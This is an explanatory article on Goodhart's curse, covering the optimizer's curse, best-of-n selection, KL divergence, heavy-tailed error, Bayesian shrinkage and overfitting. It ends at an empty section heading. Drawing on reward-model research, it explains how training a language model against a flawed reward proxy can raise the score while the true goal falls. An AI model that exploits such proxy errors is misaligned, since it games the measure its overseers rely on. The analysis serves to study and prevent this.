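# Goodhart's Curse: Why Optimisation That First Helps Can Later Harm

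## The pattern and the terms needed to describe it

Goodhart's curse is the tendency to select options that an imperfect measure overrates when searching for high scores on that measure. The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name while writing about artificial intelligence, but the pattern can appear wherever someone chooses by a stand-in for what they want, as when a school admits pupils by test score, a firm hires by interview, or a company trains a chatbot on predicted user approval. A little selection usually helps, since the applicant with the better score is usually the better student. Much stronger selection can undo the gain even if the measure stays the same, and sometimes leaves the chooser worse off than picking at random would have. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a teaching text on training language models from human feedback, describes the true objective getting better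 early in training and then worse.

### Goal, proxy and error

Call the quantity really wanted the goal, V. Usually nobody can observe it directly, or only at great cost, so the chooser goes by a proxy, U, the measure that stands in for it. The error is the difference between them, X = U − V. It is positive where the proxy overstates the goal and negative where it understates it. (The letters follow Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso's *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a mathematical study of what reward errors do in language-model training. Other papers use other letters for the same three things.)

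In AI the proxy is often a reward model, which is a model trained on human or machine judgements to score another system's outputs. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that people have to check carefully whether an answer is helpful or accurate, so the company trains a model to predict their verdicts and optimises for the predicted verdicts. This makes experiments difficult, because researchers still have to measure the effect on the goal itself. To avoid using human judges for this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model in their place. A score used this way is a gold reward, which researchers trust more than the proxy and record but do not optimise.

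The base distribution is the spread of options that would arise with no selection on the proxy. For a firm that is hiring, it is everyone who applies, and for a language model, it is the answers the model would give before anyone filters them or trains it further. When people report that a test "correlates well" with performance, they are normally describing the base distribution, or something close to it, because that is where they had data. The options that remain after selection have a different distribution.

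### The law and the curse

Goodhart's law is the older idea. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, at a conference on monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person account of the remark, describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people now quote comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, points out that she was writing about examination results.

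Both wordings describe a measure that stops being informative, but not what happens to the goal. For example, an exam that no longer separates strong pupils from weak ones may still have made all of them study harder.

Yudkowsky's curse combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a result in decision analysis by James Smith and Robert Winkler. They showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. *Goodhart's Curse*, the entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital that defines the term, states that neutrally optimising a proxy U of V "seeks out upward divergence of U from V".

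"Neutrally" here means that nobody has to intend to exploit the errors. Since U = V + X, an option can reach the top of a ranking by U because its V is high or because its X is high, and the ranking does not separate the two. The top of the list therefore holds more than its share of overrated options, and a wider search reaches rarer errors.

Even so, this does not yet imply that the goal falls. The Arbital entry acknowledges that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse, and it credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with a case in which the goal keeps rising. If the proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the goal lags behind the proxy, but picking the highest proxy value is still the best available way to get a high goal value. Stronger selection therefore gives a better result than weaker selection, though not as good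 as the proxy suggested.

### Three ways to measure the strength of a search

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours high proxy values. Writers on the subject measure it in three main ways.

The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n options independently from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At n = 1 there is no selection. Best-of-n is crude but can be competitive. OpenAI reports that WebGPT, its system for answering questions by browsing the web, did better when it kept the best of 64 answers than when the company trained it by reinforcement learning.

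The strength of selection can also be measured by the fraction of options kept. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models selection as a cutoff, where a regulator permits only those states of the world whose metric reaches some threshold. The higher the threshold, the smaller the fraction kept. Best-of-n is only roughly like taking an option from the top 1/n, because about 35% of the time, none of ten random draws is in the top tenth.

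KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the most general of the three. It is a measure of how far the distribution after selection, P, has moved from the base distribution, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is calculated by taking the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each option, then averaging over the options that selection produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a chooser keeps the top fraction f and picks evenly within it, each option kept becomes 1/f times as likely as before, so the divergence is log(1/f), or 2.3 nats for the top tenth.

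For best-of-n the calculation takes one more step. Line the options up by proxy value and give each its rank u, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Under the base distribution u is uniform. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and under that density the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10. The calculation uses only ranks, so the proxy's units make no difference. The value grows slowly with n, so reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws.

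Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, for example, further draws can at most make the better one certain. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing without limit as n increases. For long pieces of text, where any particular output is very improbable, the formula is close to exact as long as n is small enough that the same output is unlikely to come up twice.

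KL divergence is useful because it also applies to processes with no n and no cutoff, such as reinforcement learning, which shifts a model's behaviour step by step. Within one method, more nats mean more optimisation pressure, but KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. A change to a model can move its outputs a long way without affecting the proxy, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

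### A worked example with rare flaws

Suppose, in an example simple enough to compute exactly, that 99.9 per cent of all options carry no error, so U = V, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining 0.1 per cent are flaws, with a proxy value of 2 and a true value of −10. Over the whole base distribution, the correlation between proxy and goal is about 0.525. Someone who tested the proxy on 100 random options would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no flaws and seeing perfect agreement.

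Now choose by best-of-n. With probability 0.999^n the n draws contain no flaw, and the chooser gets the highest of n even draws between 0 and 1, which averages n/(n + 1). If even one flaw comes up it outranks everything else, and the chooser gets −10. The expected goal is

0.999^n · n/(n + 1) − 10 · (1 − 0.999^n).

| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of at least one flaw | Expected proxy | Expected goal |
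|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.9% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 46 | 2.9 | 4.5% | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 1.09 | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63.2% | 1.63 | −5.96 |

The expected proxy rises throughout the table. The expected goal peaks at nine draws, returns to roughly its starting value by 46, and is close to −6 at 1,000. Overoptimisation is the range of pressure in which the proxy still rises while the goal falls, and here it begins at the tenth draw. The goal can still be above its starting value in this range. At 20 draws it is falling, but at 0.74 it is still far better than a random pick.

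The turn comes because the expected gain from each new draw shrinks quickly while the chance that it is a flaw stays at one in a thousand. Going from n to n + 1 draws raises the expected best of the ordinary options by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). A flaw lowers the result by nearly 11 points, because it takes away 10 and displaces a good option. If no flaw has come up yet, the ninth draw brings an expected gain of 0.0111 and an expected loss of 0.0109, while the tenth brings a gain of 0.0091 and the same loss. The chance of having met a flaw grows almost in proportion to n for as long as flaws remain rare in the sample.

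A proxy with rarer flaws delays the point where the goal starts to fall, but less than proportionally. If flaws were a hundred times rarer, at one option in 100,000, the goal would peak after only about ten times as many draws, near n = 94, at a value of about 0.98.

The result does not depend on best-of-n either. An option picked at random from the top tenth of proxy values has an expected goal value of 0.84. For the top hundredth, the expected goal value is −0.10, because one in ten of those options is a flaw. The top thousandth consists entirely of flaws.

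### Four outcomes under strong selection

The figure of −10 was a free choice, of course, and it decides how the story ends. With enough draws the chooser almost always ends up with a flaw, so under very strong selection the expected goal approaches whatever a flaw is really worth. Keep the flaws' proxy value at 2 and vary only their true value:

- At 1.5 the goal keeps rising. The proxy overstates these options, yet they are still the best ones available.
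- At 0.9 the goal ends up levelling off, well above where it started but short of the best ordinary options.
- At 0.5 it returns to its starting value, and all the searching has bought nothing.
- At −10 it falls far below the start.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe optimisation past a certain point as "ineffective or harmful". Those are separate outcomes on this list, and much of the disagreement about Goodhart's curse is about which to expect.

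The literature labels these outcomes inconsistently. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call a case benign when the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero among the selected options but the goal still climbs to its maximum. A collapsed correlation therefore does not by itself prove harm. Their weak case is any in which the expected goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum, which includes both levelling off and returning to the start. In their strong case, the goal falls to its minimum. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use "strong" for a regime in which the goal becomes negatively correlated with the proxy and can fall without limit. The "catastrophic" outcome of Kwa and colleagues is milder than either strong case, since the goal merely ends up no better than with no optimisation. It is safer to state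 the goal's starting value and what happens to it than to rely on these labels.

The five proposed explanations of the turn imply different outcomes. If the error is ordinary noise in the estimates, the standard result is that the goal keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy. If the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, the goal can fall back to its starting level. The goal can end up below that level if extreme options differ in kind from familiar ones, if the measure leaves out something that matters, or if people change their behaviour because of the measure.

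## Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates

The mildest explanation of Goodhart's curse is that the error is ordinary noise. Each estimate is right on average, nobody manipulates it, and the options at the top are of the same kind as the rest. In that case, picking the highest estimate leads to disappointment but usually not to harm. The essay *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the same explanation for why checkout lanes turn out slower than expected and second dates are duller than first dates.

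### Why the winner disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision maker who must choose among several options using estimates of their values from, say, a $50,000 consulting study. Finding the true values might cost millions. Smith and Winkler assumed that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the error averages zero for any option picked before seeing the estimates.

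The proof that the chosen option still disappoints takes only a few lines in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, or it would not be the pick. Its true value is no higher, or the other option would not be the best. Subtracting value from estimate gives

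U(pick) − V(pick) ≥ U(best) − V(best).

The right-hand side is the error of an option that stays the same whatever the noise, so it averages zero. The error of the chosen option therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever noise can lead to the wrong choice. This holds regardless of the shape of the noise distribution.

Smith and Winkler calculated the size of the effect for options that are all worth zero, where each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of two estimates averages 0.56, the highest of three 0.85, and the highest of ten 1.54. For 30 options the figure is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Picking the highest estimate does the chooser no harm here, because every option is worth the same, but it leads the chooser to expect more than the option is worth.

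When the options really differ, the disappointment shrinks and choosing the highest estimate does better than picking at random. Smith and Winkler gave three options true values of −1, 0 and 1, with the same noise as before. The option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. Their paper put the average disappointment at 0.22, but their 2007 correction raised it to 0.54 after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. The original figures match what one gets by comparing the highest estimate with the value of the best option instead of the chosen one. Together, the two numbers imply that the highest estimate averages 1.22 and the chosen option is worth about 0.68 on average, compared with zero for a random pick.

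Errors that the options share do less damage. If every plan for developing an oil field rests on the same guess about how much oil there is, a bad guess moves all the estimates together. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate overstates the value by half that amount on average. If the errors are always the same, the average overstatement is zero.

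The winner's curse in auctions is closely related. Several bidders estimate the value of the same thing, and the bidder with the most inflated estimate tends to win. The overestimate costs the winner money because the price they pay is based on it. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, a paper on sealed bids, lists oil leases and baseball players among the purchases to which researchers have applied the idea. A firm can similarly pick the right project but set an unsound budget by borrowing against the project's inflated estimated return.

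### The normal case

The examples so far fixed the true values, but Garrabrant's case of a normally distributed proxy and goal lets them vary. Suppose the goal V and the noise X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy U = V + X then has variance 2. Because V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of U on average, so the expected value of V is U/2 at every level of U. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which options with extreme scores on one measure tend to have less extreme scores on a related one.

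| Options searched (n) | Expected proxy of the pick | Expected goal of the pick | Highest goal value among the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The gap between proxy and goal widens from 1.1 to 2.3 as the search grows from ten options to 1,000, but the goal value never falls. A wider search is also safer, because the chance that the pick is worse than the average option is exactly 1/(n + 1), which falls from one in two with no selection to about one in 1,000 in the last row.

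More noise makes the improvement smaller without reversing it. The expected goal value is U multiplied by var(V)/(var(V) + var(X)), and this fraction is always positive. Suppose the error has 99 times the variance of the goal. The option with the highest proxy value out of 1,000 then has an expected proxy value of 32 and an expected goal value of 0.32. The proxy overstates the goal value by a factor of 100, but the chosen option is still better on average than one picked at random.

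Gregory Lewis's essay *Why the tails come apart* (2015) describes the same pattern in outcomes. The fastest servers in tennis are good players, and the best players serve fast, but the fastest servers are not the very best players. Lewis shows that this pattern can arise without a hidden drawback to excess, such as a very tall basketball player's lack of agility. He thinks such drawbacks are common, but finds it implausible that one lies behind every example.

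In Lewis's toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. Among the ten people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, the most conscientious will be about 1.5 above average in conscientiousness. Among the roughly 500 who are three above in intelligence, the most conscientious will be about 3 above. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, since the two traits add up to 6 there and 5.5 in the smaller group. But the average member of the smaller group is still richer, so anyone choosing by intelligence alone should choose from that group. Lewis argues likewise that the charity with the highest estimate is probably not the best in the world, but "your best bet remains your estimate".

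(Lewis also gives a rule of thumb that needs a correction. He writes that with an R-square of 0.5, someone four standard deviations up on the predictor will on average be two up on the outcome. That is true of a correlation of 0.5, which is an R-square of only 0.25. With an R-square of 0.5 the answer is 2.8.)

### When some estimates are much noisier than others

The reassurance depends on every option having the same amount of noise. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. When the commenter generated the labels, the highest was 60, so anyone choosing the highest label would have got 45 coins instead of 50.

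Yudkowsky's version, in the Arbital entry on Goodhart's curse, is much harsher. Five options are worth 10 and have estimates with a standard deviation of 2, while five others are worth −20 and have estimates with a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased. The highest of the five accurate estimates will be around 12, and each noisy estimate has about a 37% chance of beating that. The chance that none of them does is roughly 0.63 to the fifth power, or 10%, so choosing the highest estimate picks a bad option about 90% of the time. The highest estimate averages about 99, but the true value of the chosen option averages about −17, compared with −5 for a random pick.

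With the same numbers, stronger selection can first help and then harm, even though the noise on every option is normal and averages zero. Suppose the options come from a large pool, half of each kind, and the chooser draws n of them and keeps the one with the highest estimate. The true value of the chosen option is −5 on average with one draw and −3.2 with two. It then falls to about −4.9 with three draws and about −16 with ten.

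In this pool, an estimate near 10 comes from a good option 98% of the time. An estimate above about 16 is more likely to come from a bad option, because accurate estimates are almost never that high. The expected value of the goal therefore rises with the proxy up to around 10, then falls steeply. The overall correlation between proxy and goal is still positive, at about 0.2, so it does not reveal this reversal.

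### Bayesian shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the value instead of as the value itself. The chooser first writes down a prior, meaning a distribution of true values that seems plausible before any estimates come in. Suppose it is normal with mean m and variance τ². Next the chooser states how noisy each estimate is, as a variance σ². Bayes' rule then combines the two into

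revised estimate = m + w · (U − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 for a precise estimate, which barely changes, and near 0 for a very noisy one, which moves almost all the way to m. The chooser then ranks the options by their revised estimates.

The prior here uses the mean of Yudkowsky's ten options, −5, and their standard deviation, 15. An accurate option has σ² = 4, so its estimate gets a weight of 225/229, or 0.98, and an estimate of 12 becomes 11.7. A noisy option has σ² = 10,000, so its estimate gets a weight of 225/10,225, or 0.022, and an estimate of 96 becomes −2.8. To be chosen, the noisy option would need an estimate above 750, which would require an error of more than seven standard deviations. The chooser now gets 10 almost every time instead of −17.

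If all the options share the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage moves every estimate towards m by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. In the normal case above, it halves each estimate. This removes the disappointment but keeps the same choice, which was already sound.

An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but people choosing between options know only the estimates. The revised figure is the average true value of options with the same estimate, so choosing by the estimates adds no further bias. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for online experiments at Meta, where teams launch the product changes that test well. They add that a team that tests one change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests still has to correct for that selection separately.

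In their simulations, shrinkage with the right prior removed the selection bias whatever the threshold for launching. When the true effects had much heavier tails than the prior, meaning that very large effects were more common than the prior assumed, ordinary shrinkage did worse than leaving the estimates alone because it shrank the estimates of real successes.

Mudd and colleagues then checked the estimates from 167 real experiments against repeat runs on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%. Their method, which shrinks very large estimates less, reduced it by 21%. This is good evidence that shrinkage helps where large estimates often reflect large effects. Their method would be wrong for Yudkowsky's options, where a very large estimate is a sign of noise. With zero as the centre and the same prior variance, it would cut a noisy estimate of 96 only to about 18,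 which would still rank above the accurate estimates.

### What if the prior is wrong?

Yudkowsky objects that the remedy requires a perfect prior and perfect knowledge of the variances. If either contains a large flaw somewhere, a wide enough search will find the options that benefit from it. In the example with ten options, a mistake about either can remove nearly all the benefit of shrinkage. If the chooser believes that true values have a standard deviation of 100 instead of 15, shrinkage becomes so weak that a bad option wins 84% of the time. If the prior is right but the chooser thinks the noisy estimates have a standard deviation of 10, a bad option wins 88% of the time.

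A Bayesian can reply that the calculation should also include uncertainty about the prior and the variances. In a hierarchical model, these quantities have their own probability distributions, and the data help estimate them. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did his own paper a year after theirs.

Suppose the chooser knows that the pool contains both kinds of option, but not which is which. An estimate as high as 100 is then strong evidence that the option is a noisy one, so the chooser revises its value to about −20. The chooser instead picks an option with an estimate close to 10, which yields a good option about 98% of the time and an average value of about 9.4.

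This answers the objection only for the kinds of mistake the model allows for. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the noise version of Goodhart's law, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* The guarantees for Bayesian reasoning usually require that one of the chooser's hypotheses be true, and the world is more complicated than any set of hypotheses someone can write down. He argues that averaging several slightly wrong proxies produces another slightly wrong proxy.

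Demski prefers to require that estimates be calibrated, meaning that no systematic correction would improve them. If options rated at 100 keep turning out to be worth −20, a calibrated chooser stops believing ratings of 100. But calibration takes experience, and it offers little protection against values so extreme that the chooser has rarely seen them.

Stuart Armstrong, whose more optimistic argument Demski was answering, agreed in the comments that the set has to contain a true hypothesis. He hopes to guarantee this for human preferences by starting from a very large set of possibilities and defining the preferences through the procedure that constructs them. He and Demski agreed that extra information about uncertainty reduces the problem, but left open whether it can eliminate the problem entirely. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* similarly concludes that an ideal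 set of beliefs would avoid the curse as far as the agent's knowledge allows, but that such beliefs are hard to specify and require too much computation.

The objection probably matters less in practice when the chooser gets to see results. Meta can rerun its experiments to check whether its prior is any good, but a charity that makes a single large bet on an unfamiliar cause has far less evidence to check its prior against.

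### Overfitting and double descent

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argues that the optimizer's curse explains why the gap between proxy and goal grows, but not why the goal itself gets worse. He is right when the options are equally noisy. He models the decline as overfitting, where a statistical model keeps improving on its training data while its predictions on new data get worse. He generalises from this to what he calls the strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure effectively enough leaves the thing it was meant to measure much worse than doing nothing would have.

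Overfitting is a case of choosing among noisy estimates. The options are the possible settings of the model's parameters, and the proxy is how well each setting fits the training data. For a setting picked in advance, that fit is an unbiased estimate of the fit to new data. But each added parameter adds settings to the search, and many of them make wild predictions. Their true performance is poor, and their measured performance varies a lot from one sample to the next, much like that of Yudkowsky's noisy options.

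The effect can be calculated exactly for a simple least-squares regression. An outcome has a variance of 4, to which ten useful predictors contribute 0.3 each and noise contributes 1. An analyst with 100 observations fits the useful predictors first, then adds useless ones. All the predictors are independent and normal with variance 1. With p predictors, from 10 up to 98, the expected squared error is 1 − p/100 on the training data and 99/(99 − p) on new data.

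| Predictors | Error on training data | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 2.38 | 2.63 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 4.13 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 99 |
| 200 | 0 | 3.51 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.81 |

Lower values are better here. The fit to the training data improves until it is perfect. On new data, the first ten predictors reduce the error a great deal and the rest increase it. By 75 predictors the error is higher than with none, and at 98 it is about 25 times what it was at the start. Engineers usually detect this rise in error by testing the model on data they kept out of training.

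The last two rows show that the error can fall again once there are more predictors than observations. Many different settings then fit the training data perfectly, and the analyst in this example takes the one with the smallest coefficients. The error on new data drops from 99 to about 3.5. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows.

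Sohl-Dickstein illustrates overfitting with ten data points. A model with four parameters can't fit them exactly, so it produces a smooth curve that passes near them. A model with ten can just fit them exactly, but only by swinging wildly between the points. A model with 10,000 passes through all ten and stays smooth. Overfitting is worst when the model has barely enough freedom to satisfy the proxy, because it then has none left to do anything else well.

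So a larger set of options does not always cause more harm, even when the proxy score is at its maximum. The harm also depends on which of the top-scoring options the process selects. A preference for small coefficients helped the analyst recover from the disastrous result at 98 predictors, though not fully to the 1.11 that ten predictors gave. Sohl-Dickstein reports that making models bigger works surprisingly well in machine learning, but he thinks the same approach would be a terrible way to fix institutions that pursue the wrong goals. Institutions may have nothing comparable to steer the choice among high-scoring options towards the harmless ones.

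## When the error has heavier tails than the goal

When every estimate is equally noisy and the noise is normal, a wider search always finds better options. But if the error is occasionally enormous, strong selection on the proxy can lose everything that mild selection gained, even when the error is still independent of the goal and every estimate is still equally noisy.

Thomas and Kwa (2023) made this argument in the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which they later developed into *Catastrophic Goodhart* with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reached much the same view in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They concluded that the effect of strong selection depends on how heavy the error's tails are compared with the goal's.

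### The cheapest way to a high score

An option has a high proxy value when V + X is large. Many combinations of V and X can produce the same large sum, and the most common combination among options that reach it is the least improbable one.

If the goal value V and the error X are independent standard normal variables that sum to 4, the probability density of a pair is proportional to exp(−(V² + X²)/2). This gives e^−4 for 2 + 2 and e^−8 for 4 + 0, so the even split is about 55 times as likely. Normal tails thin out so quickly that two moderately high values are more likely than one extreme value. Thomas and Kwa point out that fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above. A very high proxy value therefore usually comes with a fairly high goal value.

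If V and X both have the density 2/x³ for values above 1, and their sum is 100, the split 99 + 1 is about 16,000 times likelier than 50 + 50. An option with a proxy value of 100 therefore almost always combines one ordinary value with one huge one. When V and X have the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the huge one. When the error X has the heavier tail, the huge value is nearly always the error.

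The exponential distribution separates the two cases. When tails shrink like exp(−x^c), the goal and the error are most likely to share the sum if c is above 1, while one of them is most likely to make up most of it if c is below 1. At c = 1, every split of the same sum is equally likely.

### Why the goal rises and then falls back

Kwa and colleagues proved two theorems about a chooser who keeps only the options with a proxy value of at least t, then raises t. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average.

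The first theorem covers heavy-tailed error. It requires X to be subexponential, which means that the sum of two draws exceeds a large value about twice as often as a single draw does, because one big draw is usually responsible. It also requires the tail of V to be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) must go to zero for some p above 1. Then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

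In other words, the selected options end up no better on average than options picked at random.

The second theorem covers error with tails lighter than any exponential, such as normal error. It requires that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. If V also has no upper limit, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit, however heavy or light V's tail is.

An option worth v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. Better options can pass with a smaller error, so they pass more often, but how much more often depends on the error's tail. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1. At a threshold of 3, an option worth 2 is 9 times as likely to pass as one worth 0. At a threshold of 5 it is 2.8 times as likely, and at 100 only 1.04 times. A low threshold therefore favours better options and raises the average goal value. At a very high threshold, both options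 are almost equally likely to pass, so the average falls back towards its original value. Kwa and colleagues describe this as error redirecting the optimisation pressure from V to X.

With normal error of standard deviation 1, the advantage instead grows as the threshold rises. The option worth 2 is about 120 times as likely as the option worth 0 to pass a threshold of 3, and about 4,700 times as likely to pass a threshold of 5.

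A few options pass because V itself is close to t. Their goal values are so large that even a small share of them could keep the average high. The condition on p prevents this by making their share shrink faster than 1/t.

If the error is independent of the goal, the average goal value of the selected options can't fall below the starting average, E[V]. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical appendix to the original post, gives a short proof. Among options with a given error x, the chooser keeps exactly those with V ≥ t − x. Discarding the lowest values of a distribution can't lower its average, so the options kept have an average goal value of at least E[V]. This holds for every x, so it also holds for all the selected options together.

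### Three kinds of error compared

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through several combinations of goal and error. The table follows their approach for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each kind of error is scaled so that the proxy correlates at 0.9 with the goal over the whole base distribution. The power-law error's density falls as x^−3.5.

| Options kept | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, exponential error | Expected goal, power-law error |
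|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The three columns are almost the same down to the top 10%, so someone who had selected only mildly could not tell from the results which kind of error they had.

When the error is exponential, the goal reaches a plateau. Once the threshold is above 1, every option needs a positive error to pass, and a good option's advantage over a bad one stays the same as the threshold rises, so further selection neither helps nor harms. The plateau is lower for less accurate proxies, but never below 0.5.

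With normal error, the goal keeps improving, although the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options fades very slowly to zero. When the goal is also normal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the correlation persists until the fraction of options kept falls to about exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. For a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99, this fraction is about one in 50 billion.

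With power-law error, the average goal value of the selected options rises, then falls sharply and returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. During the fall, the proxy is negatively correlated with the goal among the selected options. A bad option needs a larger error to pass than a good one, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. At a threshold of 10, options worth 0 that pass have an average proxy value of 16.7, while options worth 1 that pass average 16.0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation can fall to about −0.5.

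The goal may also follow a power law. If its tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options approaches 1, and the proxy is excellent. If the error's tail is heavier, selection eventually backfires, but sometimes only when it is very strong. In one of their examples, with a very small error, the effect appeared only when about one option in four million was selected.

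For log-normal error, their numerical results showed the goal rising, falling and then rising again to a higher level, though they caution that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it cannot last, because the first theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers log-normal error and implies that the goal returns to its average.

### How selective is too selective?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the heavy-tailed cases. They suggest that if the proxy has a correlation of ρ with the goal, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this rule, a chooser needs to keep at least the top 49% when the correlation is 0.9, and at least the top 14% when it is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

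Taken literally, the rule would forbid nearly all selection by test, interview or citation count. It is far too cautious even for the power-law error in the table, where the goal peaks at about the top 10%, and the top 1% is still better than the top 49%. With a correlation of 0.99, the peak comes at about the top 3.5%. The rule is right that a more accurate proxy makes stronger selection safe, and that the improvement needed is surprisingly large. But the turning point depends on the tails, which a correlation does not measure.

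A simulation by Kwa and colleagues provides another check. They gave the goal a standard deviation of 2 and, in most cases, the error a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between the proxy and the goal was about 0.89. At that correlation, the rule would allow selecting the top half, or roughly the better of two draws. They used best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws and repeated each search 100 times. With normal error, the goal rose throughout. They also tried six combinations in which the error was log-normal or had a Student's t distribution, which has power-law tails. In five of these, the goal began to fall only after about 100 to 1,000 draws, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With the most extreme error, drawn from a Lévy distribution with infinite variance, the goal never rose noticeably above its starting value.

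### Heavy tails from unknown noise

Error can have heavy tails even if each measurement has normal noise. Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023) describes a government programme that tests 2,000 health treatments. Their true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half, but a reader of the results doesn't know which trials are which. The treatments in the noisier trials are no worse than the others.

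The expected quality is half the measured result in a precise trial and a tenth of it in a noisy one. As with Yudkowsky's options, a very high result also suggests that the trial was noisy. By Neyman's formula, the expected quality is 0.64 for a result of 2.5 but only 0.52 for a result of 4.5. It then rises again, reaching about 1 for a result of 10.

Neyman then lets the noise level vary continuously, with a log-normal distribution, so that no result is too extreme to be noise. The expected quality now peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and keeps falling as results get higher. No result makes it probable that a treatment belongs in the top quarter. The best choice is a treatment with a result near 2.8. A programme that promotes the highest result would do worse the more treatments it tested.

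This may be the most common way heavy tails arise. Studies, interviews and expert ratings vary in reliability, and the people who use them seldom know by how much.

### A small KL divergence does not prevent it

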